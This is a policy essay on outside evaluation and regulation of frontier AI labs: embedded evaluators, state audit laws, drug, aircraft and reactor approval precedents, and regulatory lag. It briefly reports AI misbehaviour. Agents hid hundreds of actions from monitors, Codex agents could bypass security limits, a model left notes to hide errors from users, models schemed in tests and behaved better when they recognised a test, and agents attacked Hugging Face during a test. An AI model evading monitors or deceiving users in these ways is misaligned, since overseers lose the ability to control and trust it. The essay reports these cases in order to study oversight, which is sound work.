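This work takes time. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack planned to spend two days on site but spent six. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries to review, and the AI-assisted analysis cost roughly $400,000 in computing credits. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the AI agents' work was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident", as reported in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Findings from short visits also go out of date quickly, since companies keep changing their monitors and giving agents new permissions. A company that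 knows when a visit is coming can also tidy up first.

Developers have reasonable worries about letting outsiders in. An evaluator may overhear trade secrets unrelated to the assessment, and a court may order the company to hand over an evaluator's report, as one did with a consultant's report on a data breach at the bank Capital One. Company laptops, a ban on taking copies away and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a rival would reduce the risk to trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator under such limits could be less of a risk than an employee, who may be free to join a rival immediately. The legal risk is harder to remove, and perhaps nobody should try too hard to remove it, because an assessment that could never embarrass the company would not be very useful.

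### METR at Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators with ongoing access. Sam Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would match this. Reuters reported in October that, in negotiations, both companies had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, although a person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open.

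Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. METR will publish its own assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot block these assessments but can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what was removed.

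Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture are off limits. Only the architecture seems likely to affect the safety findings much. For instance, if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, METR might be able to measure the loss of monitorability but not find out what caused it.

METR is the only evaluator at the highest of three levels of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at the lowest, where evaluators do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, which disclosed the gap in the company's bioweapon filters. There are good reasons for caution about publishing on biological weapons, but the outside reviewer has the weakest right to publish its findings on a subject where Anthropic has already made a serious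 mistake. Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review.

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners that banking regulators station permanently inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, pointing out that large banks get whole teams with decades of established procedure. Bank examiners also work for a government agency that can give the bank orders, whereas METR has to persuade Anthropic to act.

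### OpenAI's November pilot

OpenAI had already hosted a test of its monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August, with one researcher each from METR and Redwood. The researchers found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, and a possible way for OpenAI's Codex agents to get around security limits and act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its live safeguards, but the researchers have not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

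On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; agreed models and periods; approved staff |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; a broader study of monitors is not yet agreed |
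| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Its team of six will test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their controls, that tough tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. These claims are unsettled, and OpenAI has reported that during training GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo will be able to query intermediate checkpoints and see training results, including the model's reasoning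 and rewards. It plans one report on training incentives and another on testing, internal use and detection.

OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but it has agreed not to do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. It also chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. Readers would then know that evidence was missing, but they might not know how important it was.

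Critics say this is much less than the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts the Apollo team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This seems like the worst restriction, because employees who think managers are ignoring a danger are the most likely to want a private conversation.

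The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn also object. Tomek Korbak, who had been the company's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, called the September pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. Mikita Balesni says he saw outside auditors in his last week negotiating over small improvements in access that Altman had already publicly promised. Mowshowitz thinks the dismissals, justified or not, may make the remaining staff more nervous about helping outsiders.

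OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and the company has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its outside assurance work, says the evaluators are getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

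The point about standards is true but not very persuasive. By November, METR had published a proposal for a much broader alignment assessment, and Anthropic had put a more generous arrangement into practice. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's scope is narrower than METR proposed. Still, the four studies are useful, and no law required them. Mowshowitz welcomes them for that reason but points out that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. That gap matters because a company can ignore even excellent monitors.

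### What governments have added

OpenAI says the pilot also supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro. President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the accord on 29 September. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported that month. The deadlines for the auditors and internal controls fall in December 2026 and January 2027, so there is almost no record to judge yet. NDTV Profit reported in September that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". If OpenAI can count evaluators it chose towards the accord, other signatories will probably expect to do the same.

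State laws can be enforced, but most require less. California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. It also requires large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, so a developer that used none can comply by saying so. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act similarly relies on published safety plans and incident reports, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For companies that spend billions of dollars on AI, the publicity from a violation would probably hurt more than the fine.

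Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance, according to Charnock and colleagues. The audit covers the law's requirements, which centre on publishing a safety framework, so an auditor could find a company fully compliant even if its framework was too weak. An annual audit is also infrequent for systems that change every few weeks. But unlike the pilots, it doesn't depend on the company's willingness to take part.

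Two other California bills deal with auditors. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state's Attorney General approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. This was close to Ball's plan and shared its weaknesses. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report misconduct by them. Such a register could expose dishonest auditors, but it would do little about the pressure on honest auditors to avoid findings that lose them clients.

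### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays

Credit rating agencies are the best-known warning about auditors who depend on the companies they judge. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that turned home loans into securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, so an agency that was too strict could lose business to a rival. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. About 83 percent of the mortgage securities that received this rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

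Besides the conflict of interest, another cause was that the agencies used models that badly underestimated how far house prices could fall across the whole country at once. A completely independent auditor of frontier AI could make the same kind of mistake with today's tests.

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. But it does accept access and computing credits from the companies, and it cannot do the work without them. This dependence lets a company put pressure on an evaluator it doesn't pay. There are only about five frontier laboratories, so an evaluator that annoyed one of them could lose access to about a fifth of the companies it studies.

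Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying the firm for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's part of the pilot looks a lot like contract work. The work may be good, but a firm is a poor choice to tell the public whether a client is safe if that client might one day buy it.

Evaluators have rules about conflicts of interest. Apollo Research removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from the team that evaluates it. Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to keep editorial control, avoid payments that depend on the result, and either rotate staff or make them wait before joining a developer they have assessed. These measures are sensible and fairly easy to adopt, but they work better against an individual's temptation to please a future employer than against an organisation's wish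 to be invited back.

The Illinois audits may come closest to the old credit-rating business, because the law guarantees demand and each developer hires its own auditor. One remedy is to have a third party assign the auditors and pay them from a fee on all developers. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a similar system for credit ratings, but the final law called for a study first and regulators never adopted the system. Another remedy is for the government to do the audits itself. Khan argues that with so few laboratories, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from scratch. The government would still need enough skilled staff, and the administration would have to let them publish their findings.

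### Whether publicity can replace a veto

Advice without a veto has worked fairly well when the remedy required little sacrifice. Anthropic fixed its unmonitored helper agents within a day, and OpenAI says it has repaired the flaws in its monitoring. Both companies could correct the software without giving up a product, and they had little reason to refuse.

Claude Opus 4, which came out in 2025, was a harder case. Apollo Research tested an early version and advised Anthropic not to deploy it. The version Anthropic eventually released schemed about half as often when the testers gave it no particular goal, but showed no significant improvement when they strongly urged it to pursue one. Apollo says in *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* that it still does not know whether its advice was right or overly cautious. One advantage of having no veto is that an evaluator can warn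 against releasing a model on incomplete evidence without keeping a useful model off the market if the warning is wrong. However, the comparison between the two versions doesn't show how much of the improvement was due to Apollo, and Anthropic alone decided that the improvement was enough.

Publicity can also come too late. Suppose an evaluator publishes its quarterly report on 1 January. Ten days later it finds that the company's monitors miss a particular kind of sabotage by a model due for release on 1 February. Its next report is due on 1 April, so the public would hear about the problem two months after the launch, or later if the company argued over redactions. A veto would apply before the release, but a less restrictive fix would be to let evaluators publish a short notice of any serious unresolved finding before a model goes out, even if the details have to wait.

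A published warning also has little effect unless somebody acts on it. Customers might leave, though many will care more about how well the model writes code. The courts may matter more, because if a company released a model despite an evaluator's written warning and the model then caused the harm described, the victims would find it much easier to show that the company had failed to take reasonable care. But a company that understands this may decide not to invite evaluators at all.

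Evaluators can also take a finding higher up the company. Charnock and colleagues suggest going first to a named senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body, and in exceptional cases to a government agency. In many companies, it has been unclear who that employee would be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared the published policies of twelve companies and found that only Anthropic's described in detail anything close to a dedicated executive risk officer. The policies also left unclear who had the final decision or a veto. OpenAI has since named the leaders who could stop a training run under its September guidelines, but they are all its own executives. A board is less tied to the launch schedule, though its members may know little about monitors and will also hear management's side.

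The last step, telling a government agency, could give a finding real force, but only if the agency can act on it. CAISI can't block a model, and the Commerce Department had to stretch its export controls to block one in June. Charnock and colleagues expect this step to be hard to establish while the assessments remain voluntary, since a company that dislikes it can decline to host evaluators. Congress could solve both problems by requiring the largest developers to host evaluators and giving an agency a narrow power to halt a model when the evaluators report a serious danger that the company has refused to fix. The agency would then have evidence from people who had watched the model inside the company.

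## Evidence from drug, aircraft and reactor approval

An agency with the power to halt a model could err by approving a harmful one or delaying a useful one. People hurt by a badly tested product can often find out what happened to them, while those who die waiting for a drug may never learn that it existed. A regulator who wants to avoid blame will therefore tend to delay. Governments have required approval for drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors for decades, long enough to look for both kinds of error.

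### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

Before 1962, an American company could sell a new drug unless the FDA rejected its evidence of safety within a time limit of at most 180 days. The company did not have to prove that the drug worked, and the government hardly supervised its tests on people.

An application to sell thalidomide, a sedative, reached the FDA in 1960. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer who handled it, held it up because she thought the testing inadequate. Meanwhile, thousands of women in other countries who had taken the drug in early pregnancy gave birth to babies with severe deformities. Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977) describes how the United States escaped most of the disaster, but not all of it. Doctors there had received over 2.5 million "experimental" tablets and did not have to tell patients that the drug was experimental. About 20,000 people took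 it, and ten of the women among them had deformed babies. The FDA had used its power over sales to keep thalidomide off the market, but the American harm came from testing, which the agency barely controlled.

Congress responded with amendments that abolished the time limit, required proof of effectiveness and gave the FDA control over human trials. A company now submits its animal results and a test plan before it gives the drug to anyone. It then runs and pays for the trials itself, checking for toxicity in healthy volunteers and then for safety and effectiveness in patients, and sends the results to the FDA for a decision. Seidman reports that the drug maker Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for a new product in 1938, 430 pages for one in 1958 and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968.

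The new rules might not have kept thalidomide off the market. An article from the Cato Institute (2024) quotes two drug researchers who believe that the FDA would still have approved it. Their argument depends on the strain of rodent used in testing. If they are right, the best defence of the 1962 law is its control of trials. A planned trial that excluded pregnant women would have exposed far fewer of them than 1,200 doctors did by handing out tablets.

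### What slower drug approval cost

*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) gives the best-known estimate of how the amendments affected the number of new drugs. An average of 41.5 drugs with a previously unsold chemical formula reached the American market each year from 1951 to 1962, compared with 16.1 from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how much of the fall the amendments had caused, Peltzman fitted a model to the years 1948 to 1962 that predicted new drugs from the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already on sale. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year without the amendments, so he attributed the whole decline to them.

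Peltzman then used prices and market shares to estimate consumer surplus, the value buyers get from a product beyond what they pay. The surplus from each year's new drugs had fallen by about $42 million a year. Because a good drug stays useful, he treated this as a permanent annual loss, worth $420 million at a discount rate of 10 percent (42 ÷ 0.10). His final estimate of the loss was $300 million to $400 million for each year the law was in force, plus about $50 million from weaker price competition. Patients did waste less money on useless drugs, but he thought this saved well under $100 million. The net effect resembled a tax of 5 to 10 percent on all drug purchases. He concluded that an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have produced much the same data.

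After Milton Friedman publicised the study's findings in Newsweek, FDA officials attacked them at Senate hearings, according to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976).

The study's model rests on only 15 years of data, and its own comparison with Britain gives a smaller effect. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960 and 1961 but only 0.52 times as many from 1966 to 1971, a relative fall of 54 percent. The model implied a 66 percent fall for the same later years. Peltzman replied that American rules also discouraged British companies that hoped to sell in the United States, which is plausible but hard to measure.

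Peltzman's evidence on useless drugs is shakier. He assumed that doctors would discover within four years whether a drug worked, and found that they kept prescribing the older drugs. But Seidman points out that doctors learn little from their own patients without large controlled experiments and rely heavily on what manufacturers tell them, so steady sales may only reflect successful advertising. When Peltzman turned to expert evaluations by the American Medical Association, 16 of 80 drugs (20 percent) from just before the law looked ineffective or poor value, compared with 9 of 94 (under 10 percent) from after it. He discounted this fall because it could have been due to chance (the risk was about 7 percent) and the sums of money were small.

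The estimate also leaves out unusually harmful and unusually beneficial drugs. Peltzman covered these in a longer study, where he weighed occasional disasters like thalidomide against delays to major advances. Seidman calls that exercise highly speculative. The law very probably reduced the number of new drugs by a lot, but whether it left patients worse off overall depends on how many disasters it prevented and how many breakthroughs it delayed, which nobody can count.

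### Faster reviews and Vioxx

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and the agency promised to decide most applications within six to ten months. Philipson and Sun (2007), in *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?*, estimated that getting drugs sooner was worth $18 billion to $31 billion to patients and companies, and that the harm from drugs later withdrawn from the market was at most $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. A separate paper on the same law, *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008), estimated the gain at $14 billion to $31 billion.

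The safety figure covers nine withdrawn drugs. Patients lost an estimated 55,600 years of life to them, with each year valued at $100,000 to $300,000. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic in one respect, because it attributes all the harm to faster reviews, although the FDA might have approved some of the nine anyway. But the death counts are based on reports that patients, doctors and companies sent to the FDA, and most side effects go unreported.

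Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks, shows how much this matters. The reports implied 1,349 deaths. In 2005, David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues instead used California patients' medical records to estimate that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 heart attacks nationally. If 44 percent were fatal, as they assumed, at least 38,000 people died. Even if a year of life is valued at $100,000 and future years are discounted at 9 percent, the loss from those deaths would be about $32 billion, slightly more than the highest estimate of the benefit from all the faster reviews.

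Another FDA official dismissed Graham's figure as a mathematical model, and a slower review might also have approved Vioxx. Still, a single wrongful approval of a popular product could cancel years of gains from faster approval. Average approval times and success rates are poor measures of a regime whose worst mistake is much larger than its typical one.

Delay can be just as harmful when the need is urgent. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the accelerated approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits". The companies still ran trials on tens of thousands of volunteers, and the FDA authorised the first vaccine three weeks after the request. This is strong evidence for reviewing good data quickly, but not for approving products without it.

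### Aircraft and the 737 MAX

The maker of a new airliner applies to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for approval of the design. The company and the agency agree on which standards apply and how the company will use calculations, ground tests and flights to show that it meets them. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that software has its own standard, DO-178C, which requires companies to document and trace their work throughout the software's life.

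The FAA has never had enough engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of a manufacturer's own employees to approve work on its behalf. These employees know the design best, and delegating to them lets the agency concentrate on whatever is new or dangerous. But the agency may have to rely on the company to identify what is new or dangerous.

Boeing applied for approval of the 737 MAX in January 2012 and received it in March 2017. FAA staff spent 110,000 hours on the review and took part in 297 test flights. They still missed the importance of MCAS, software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down in certain conditions and could act on the reading of a single sensor. During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful without properly updating the safety assessment it had given the FAA. By then the agency had delegated most of the certification plans to Boeing.

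Faulty sensor readings set off the MCAS software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. An international panel of aviation authorities later found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the system.

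The FAA also made a mistake after the first crash by letting the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The agency's own analysis suggested that, without a fix, the MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The second crash came less than five months after the first, and regulators then grounded the MAX in the United States for 20 months.

If the FAA had done every check itself, it might still have missed the fault, but it would have been harder to mislead. In 2020 Congress tightened the rules on delegation and gave the FAA more say over which company employees may act for it. Congress did not abolish delegation, which would probably have required the FAA to hire thousands of engineers. American airlines had gone about a decade without a major crash before the MAX disasters, which suggests that the system usually works, although pilot training,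 air traffic control and accident investigations also contributed to that record.

### Whether regulation made reactors safer or scarcer

In the United States, a company needs permission both to build a nuclear reactor and to operate it. It submits an analysis of the design, the site and possible accidents to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose engineers review the company's calculations and do some of their own. The company behind two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied in March 2008 and got its licences in February 2012. Construction took much longer, and the first reactor entered service in 2023. The small-reactor company NuScale applied for approval of a design at the end of 2016, passed the technical review in 2020 and received final certification in 2023. It said it had spent over $500 million on the application. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission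 to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months.

Britain has relied on safety cases for nuclear power since 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. The operator has to keep the safety case up to date until the plant closes, and can use it to justify an unfamiliar design that a fixed checklist would not fit. The danger is "paper safety", in which a company writes a thick document to confirm what it has already decided.

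Critics of American regulation point out that the commission approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. Utilities burned coal instead. Kharecha and Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution worldwide since 1971, so each unbuilt reactor probably led to more deaths. But high interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand than utilities had expected also discouraged construction. Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that safety rules explained only part of the rise in the cost of containment buildings, the thick shells around reactors, and that poor productivity on building sites also contributed.

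Supporters can point to containment buildings. When part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, the containment building held in most of the radioactive material. Chernobyl had no comparable structure, and its accident in 1986 contaminated large parts of Europe. This is persuasive evidence for containment, but it provides little evidence about the thousands of smaller requirements that came later.

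Accident statistics cannot settle the dispute. Suppose a stricter rule cuts the yearly chance of a serious accident at each reactor from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. For 100 reactors running for 40 years, the expected number of serious accidents would fall from 0.4 to 0.04. The most likely number is zero with or without the stricter rule, so 40 years without a serious accident would not show whether the rule had been worth its cost.

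A licence also cannot make up for a regulator that avoids awkward questions. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear governance before the Fukushima disaster of 2011. The plant's operator had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami of more than 15 metres was possible, far above what the plant could withstand, but gave the regulator that figure only four days before the tsunami struck. As with the 737 MAX, approval depended on information that the company controlled.

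### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Several AI proposals borrow from these agencies, but frontier models differ from the older products in ways that matter for approval.

| Question | Drugs | Aircraft | Reactors | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can tests reveal the harm before approval? | Usually, if it is common | Usually, for known kinds of failure | Partly, through calculation and tests of components | For some dangerous skills, but poorly for loss of control |
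| Does the product stay fixed? | Yes | Mostly, and major changes need approval | Mostly, and major changes need approval | No |
| Does the regulator have its own experts? | Yes | Yes, but it delegates many checks | Yes | A few |
| Does the danger begin before sale or operation? | Mainly for trial volunteers | Mainly for test crews | Very little before fuel is loaded | Yes |

Drug trials are good at detecting common side effects. A trial with 3,000 people has a 95 percent chance of including at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in 1,000, but only a 3 percent chance if it affects one in 100,000. An AI tester can easily run 3,000 attempts at a task, but the same arithmetic applies only if the model behaves in the test as it would in use. Observation doesn't change how a patient's liver responds to a drug, but a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

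Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue in *An FDA for AI?* that drug regulators know most of the things that can go wrong, such as liver damage, and have good statistics on them, whereas frontier AI has no established indicators of catastrophic risk. They add that AI testers tend to examine only the scenarios they have already imagined. AI testing is most like drug testing when the danger is narrow. For example, testers can run something much like a drug trial by giving novices a model and measuring whether it helps them with part of a weapons task.

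Approval also depends on people using the same product the agency tested. A pill contains the same molecule years later, but developers and customers can retrain a model or connect it to new tools. The late change to MCAS is a better comparison than any drug, because the danger came from a software revision that the reviewers did not fully understand. Even drug regulators struggle to follow up after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008 that found companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 promised follow-up studies five years later.

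The older agencies give some reason to think a regulator can build expertise over time. The FDA began in 1906 with the power to remove bad drugs from sale, gained a safety review in 1938 and could demand proof of effectiveness only in 1962, building up its knowledge along the way. An AI agency that started with a broad veto would have to learn while making its hardest decisions, and would probably delegate many of the checks to developers, as the FAA did with Boeing. Carpenter and Ezell note that American government agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. An AI agency would need far fewer, because there are only a few frontier developers, but it would need enough to notice when a company had left something out.

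An agency's power to veto a product can also improve a company's behaviour before the agency uses it. Regulators usually want more proof than companies do, so companies run more tests. A drug company wants its next product approved, which gives it a reason to be honest about the current one. Frontier developers release new models often, so this incentive could work on them too. This is one of the better arguments for approval, and it does not require the agency to be right every time.

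The comparison with drugs fails most clearly before release. A failed drug can be stored without harming anyone, but thieves can steal an unreleased model, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a test. Reactor licensing handles this better because the company needs permission before it loads fuel. However, engineers can describe a reactor's physics in detail before they build it, while an AI developer seeking permission to train a model cannot reliably predict what it will be able to do.

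Control of human trials may therefore be the part of drug regulation that transfers best to AI. The FDA can require changes to an unsafe trial, or stop it, without deciding whether the drug should be sold. An AI agency could review how a developer isolates and monitors its riskiest tests, and stop the tests if those precautions failed. OpenAI's precautions in July 2026 looked safe on paper, so the agency would need inspectors who could check the isolation themselves.

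## How slowly rules and reviews move compared with AI

By the time a government has written a rule, developers may be building a different kind of model. Regulatory lag is the time between a change in the technology and a rule or decision that accounts for it. It includes the time needed to make a rule, to decide a particular case under it, and to update it once it no longer fits. These delays can vary widely. The European Union took years to write its AI rules, while the White House's reviews in the summer of 2026 took two or three weeks.

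### Making a rule

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT came out. The proposal had no special rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them during the negotiations. The Act came into force in August 2024, but the Commission could not use its enforcement powers over general-purpose models until August 2026, more than five years after its proposal. The duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but an amending law moved the dates to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the technical standards were not ready.

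American states have moved faster. California's disclosure law took effect in January 2026, 15 months after Governor Newsom vetoed its stricter predecessor. New York's RAISE Act passed the legislature in June 2025 and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's audit law was still among the "recent and pending" state measures in June 2026, and its first audits are due in 2028. These laws mainly require companies to publish, report or hire an auditor. A licensing law would probably take longer, because a government would also have to set up an agency and write approval standards.

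A rule can also be dropped before it takes effect. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on how governments should prepare for advanced AI, describes a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden. The rule would have required developers of the most advanced systems to report their safety tests and security measures. Winter and Bullock estimate that this would have meant about five companies each sending an email every few months. The department abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

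Acting sooner also has risks. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made most of it obsolete almost immediately. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's disclosure law, describes the same dilemma for AI, where a government that acts too early may entrench a bad policy and one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. California made companies disclose evidence first, so that later rules would be based on better information.

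### How much changes during a delay

If a measure of AI capability doubles every T months, it grows by a factor of 2^(D/T) over a delay of D months. With a doubling time of four months, the measure grows by a factor of about 1.19 during a 30-day review and about 23 during an 18-month rulemaking.

| Delay | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
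| 30 days | 1.26 times | 1.19 times | 1.10 times |
| 9 months | 8.4 times | 4.8 times | 2.4 times |
| 18 months | 71 times | 23 times | 5.9 times |

These doubling times are for METR's "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete with 50 percent success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) estimated in January that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months in its original series, which began in 2019. In May the UK's AI Security Institute estimated 4.2 months for a stricter version that requires 80 percent success, and in June Anthropic estimated roughly four months. Four months is a reasonable middle estimate, but the table shows how much the results depend on the doubling time.

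The choice of test tasks also matters, because on METR's previous set the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, which would reduce the 18-month figure from 71 to 33. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), posted in November on the forum LessWrong, recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. That is fairly reassuring here, because the growth formula uses only the doubling time. But the analysis could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could change the trend.

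The factor of 23 shows how out of date the evidence behind a rule could be when the rule takes effect, but none of these figures measures danger. A model that can do 16-hour tasks is not twice as dangerous as one that can do 8-hour tasks. The risk might hardly change over several doublings and then jump when a model becomes able to complete a whole cyberattack without help.

A slow rulemaking can produce a rule for models that nobody uses any more. A slow review of a single model mainly makes everyone wait. The model can stay the same while reviewers test it, so a finding that takes 30 days can still be correct when the review ends.

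People also tend to underestimate exponential growth. Winter and Bullock point out that the International Energy Agency spent over a decade predicting that solar power's growth would level off or fall, while the industry kept growing by about 25 percent a year. At that rate, solar power doubled roughly every three years. The length of tasks AI can do doubles about nine times as fast.

### Newer readings

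The latest evidence suggests progress may be speeding up, at least on tasks that are easy to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimated how much AI was helping Anthropic build better AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI use, though it was very unsure of that figure.

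It would be a mistake to halve the four-month doubling time to two months, which would raise the 18-month factor from 23 to 512. Anthropic's index does not measure task length, and the four-month estimate already covers part of the period when progress sped up. METR also warns that the index might exaggerate the improvement and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

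How far rules lag behind AI in the future depends partly on what caused the acceleration. If AI is speeding up its own development, the doubling time could keep shrinking, but if the acceleration depends on spending, it would slow once the money ran out. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration.

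Naam also objects that benchmarks make AI look far more capable than it is at real work. Data from inside the companies suggests that models reach 80 percent reliability only on research tasks that take people about 9 minutes at Google or 16 minutes at OpenAI. Projections from METR's chart are 33 times the OpenAI figure. If the trend were right but the starting point were 33 times too high, AI's ability at real work would be about five doublings behind the chart, or 20 months at one doubling every four months. Governments would have more time, but AI's abilities would still grow by the same factor during any given delay.

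Naam thinks the growth is slower too, at least for very reliable work. At lower success rates, OpenAI's data looks more like METR's. According to OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), agents succeeded on 23 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours in March and on 35 percent of tasks lasting four to eight hours in October. Since they did better on tasks twice as long, the length they could manage at a 23 percent success rate must have more than doubled in seven months. A regulator should probably give more weight to results at low success rates if the worry is an attacker who can try repeatedly, and to results at high success rates if the worry is AI replacing researchers.

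METR's latest capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. It concludes that these capabilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities continue to grow exponentially, but that models do worse when the work requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

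### When there are too few reviewers

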